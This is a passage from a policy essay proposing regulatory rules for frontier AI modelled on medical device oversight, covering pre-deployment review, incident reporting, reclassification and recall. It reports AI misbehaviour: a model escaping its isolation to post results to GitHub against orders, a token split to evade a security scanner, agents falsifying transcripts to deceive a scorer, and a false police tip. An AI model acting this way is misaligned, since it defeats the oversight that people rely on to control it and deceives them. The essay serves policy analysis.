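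A full review before any internal use might miss problems that use later reveals, which is a good argument against requiring one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. It misbehaved in ways the company's tests had missed. In one case, OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system. The instructions for the public contest it was working on called for posting them on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so the model spent an hour finding a way around its isolation and published them there. In another, it split a password-like token into two pieces to get it past a security scanner. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access. Outside reviewers examining the model before anyone used it might have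 relied on much the same tests and passed it.

The company should therefore run a small, closely monitored internal trial before the review and expand internal use after it. There are too many research models for outsiders to examine each one, but outsiders can inspect how the models are isolated, which changes less often. The schedule below is a suggestion.

| When | What an outsider checks | Where it applies |
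|---|---|---|
| Before tests of dangerous skills, then every six months and after any breach | Whether agents can reach the internet or each other | Every developer above the computing threshold |
| Before internal use beyond a small trial group | Alignment, monitoring and the systems the model can reach | Models that may cross the threshold for cyberattacks or automating AI research |
| Before public release | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards against misuse | Every capability that requires external review |

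The first check might have prevented the Hugging Face attack if the inspector had tried to pass a message between two supposedly separate agents. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons can usually wait until the check before release, because the main worry is who will use the model, and a developer can limit access to the few employees who need that ability.

### Reporting harm

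Even a well-timed review will sometimes put a capability in the wrong class, and the regulator then depends on incident reports to discover the error. The American Enterprise Institute notes that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring frontier developers to report incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the reporting deadlines in California and New York.

| | US medical devices | Frontier AI |
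|---|---|---|
| What the maker reports | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause them if they happened again | "Critical safety incidents" |
| Deadline | Usually 30 days, or five working days if the danger needs urgent action | 15 days under SB 53, 72 hours under the RAISE Act |
| Who else must report | Hospitals and similar facilities | Nobody under SB 53, though members of the public may |
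| Follow-up studies | FDA can order them for many class II and III devices | SB 53 gives no such power |
| Changing the classification | FDA can do it on new information, by itself or after a petition | SB 53 lets developers define their own capability thresholds |

The deadlines for reporting AI incidents are shorter than the usual one for devices, but the definition of an incident matters more. Most of the critical safety incidents defined in SB 53 involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

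The Hugging Face attack shows how uncertain that exception is. The agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, always on a small scale, to deceive the scorer. A developer could argue either way about whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The device rule avoids the argument by covering malfunctions that could cause serious harm if they happened again, and an AI rule should do the same. Lehane supports a narrower duty, requiring developers to promptly notify any organisation whose protected systems their models broke into during development or testing.

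A short deadline also does little good if the developer is slow to notice the incident. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents has fewer to report.

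Under-reporting may be worse for AI than for medical devices. None of the 16 hospitals with duodenoscope outbreaks appeared to have filed the required report properly, even though they knew which device they had used. The victim of a cyberattack usually can't tell whether the attacker used a model, or which one. The developer of a hosted model can search its own records, as Anthropic did, and a reporting rule should require regular searches. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and says California must still ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

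Someone must also find out why an incident happened. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's own investigation of the July attack relied on OpenAI's voluntary cooperation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some judgement calls in drafting. Investigators with a legal right of access would have less reason for that fear because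 they wouldn't need an invitation.

### Turning reports into rates

A model could reach the internet only if the test had left a connection open, so the number of runs with an open connection is a better denominator than all 481 million transcripts. Comparing the four models with every transcript makes the number seem tiny.

Suppose a regulator receives 40 reports about model A and 10 about model B. If customers used A for 800 million tasks and B for 20 million, B has ten times as many reports per task. A regulator that didn't know the number of tasks would investigate A first. Developers should therefore report usage every month, with separate figures for models that can use tools or control other software.

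Usage figures don't correct for incidents that nobody reports. FDA can order a maker to follow patients who have a device, as it did with mesh, and an AI regulator could order a similar study. Reviewers might read a random sample of 100,000 of B's tasks and find three incidents. That would imply about 600 incidents in all, plausibly between about 120 and 1,750, compared with the 10 reported. The study would intrude on users' privacy, so the regulator should save it for serious doubts and have reviewers work on the developer's premises, with names removed from the tasks they read.

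### Raising a classification

To move a device to another class, FDA publishes a proposed order, consults an outside panel and considers public comments before it decides. This process gives makers a fair hearing, but it took years for prolapse mesh. An AI regulator that follows a similar process also needs a way to limit the danger in the meantime.

Several events should make it reconsider a capability that it has left to internal evaluation:

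- a serious incident, or a near miss that could have been serious
- an outside tester getting a model past the threshold after the developer reported that it fell short
- a new tool or method that sharply raises the scores of existing models
- a developer's admission that it can no longer rule the capability out

An event at one company should trigger reconsideration for all of them, because other developers' agents may be able to do what OpenAI's did.

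| Time after the event | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Interim limits, such as removing a tool, admitting only vetted users or stopping internal use outside isolation | A senior official at the regulator |
| 30 days | The limits end unless the panel extends them | A panel of outside experts |
| 90 days | A proposed classification, with reasons, open to comment | The regulator, with the panel's recommendation |
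| 180 days | A final classification, which developers can challenge in court | The regulator |

One official can impose the limits quickly, but only for a month, because a mistake could cost a developer a lot of money. The regulator should publish its reasons, leaving out details that would help attackers. The final classification should apply to a capability, never to a named company, which would make it harder to favour one developer over another. Developers and members of the public could petition for a stricter or looser classification, but no developer could classify its own model.

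A deadline works only if missing it has a consequence. FDA left metal hips provisionally classified for 29 years, and because makers could keep using the lighter route in the meantime, they had little reason to want a decision. For AI, the panel would have to make its recommendation by day 90. If the regulator then misses the 180-day deadline, that recommendation should take effect automatically, though the regulator could still overrule it later with published reasons.

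### Lowering a classification

If regulators only add capabilities to the list and never remove them, reviewers will eventually spend most of their time on harmless ones. Regulators should stop requiring special review for a capability once it is common and has proved harmless in practice. Finding well-known types of software flaw might qualify, for example, if every coding assistant could do it and programmers mostly used it to fix their own work.

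A capability can be common and still dangerous. If dozens of available models could help someone make a pathogen, reviewing one more would prevent less harm, because a user refused by one developer could go to another. The regulator should then put more effort into other defences. One example is a California bill, supported by Lehane, that would require companies that make DNA to order to follow federal screening standards.

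A clean record can also mislead. Suppose users have given models 30 million tasks of a certain kind with no reported incidents. If people reported every incident, the true rate could be as high as one in 10 million, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none. If people report only a tenth of incidents, the rate could be as high as one in a million, or up to 1,000 incidents a year at a billion tasks a year. Whether this is acceptable depends on how bad each incident is. The regulator also has to consider whether harm has been rare because reviewers kept dangerous models off the market, in which case ending the reviews could make it more common.

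A one-year trial would help answer that. Developers would evaluate the capability internally while outside testers rechecked a random sample, and external review would return automatically if incidents exceeded a stated rate. Rogers found no rise in reported injuries after FDA moved device types to class I, but those types had been in use for years, and few AI capabilities have such a record. The trial should begin with hosted models, where the developer can restore the old limits if the trial goes badly.

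### Recalling a model

The developer of a hosted model controls the computers it runs on, so the developer can switch the model off, return to an older version or remove a tool for every user at once. But the developer can't take back what the model has already produced. OpenAI quickly closed the long-running model's unauthorised GitHub submission, but other contestants had seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, another company's model.

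Recall is much weaker once a developer has published a model's weights. The developer can stop distributing them and ask the main download sites to remove their copies, but anyone who has a copy can keep using it, retrain it to remove its safeguards and pass it on. When Medtronic recalled the Sprint Fidelis lead, doctors could at least contact their patients and monitor the leads, but nobody has a complete list of the people who hold a model's weights. If the regulator later raises the classification, it can restrict companies that openly offer the old model as a service, but it can do little about private copies.

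If a model is close to a capability threshold, the regulator could require the developer to offer it only as a hosted service for six months before publishing the weights. Models well below the threshold should be exempt, because the delay would hinder researchers who need the weights and small developers that can't afford to run a hosted service.
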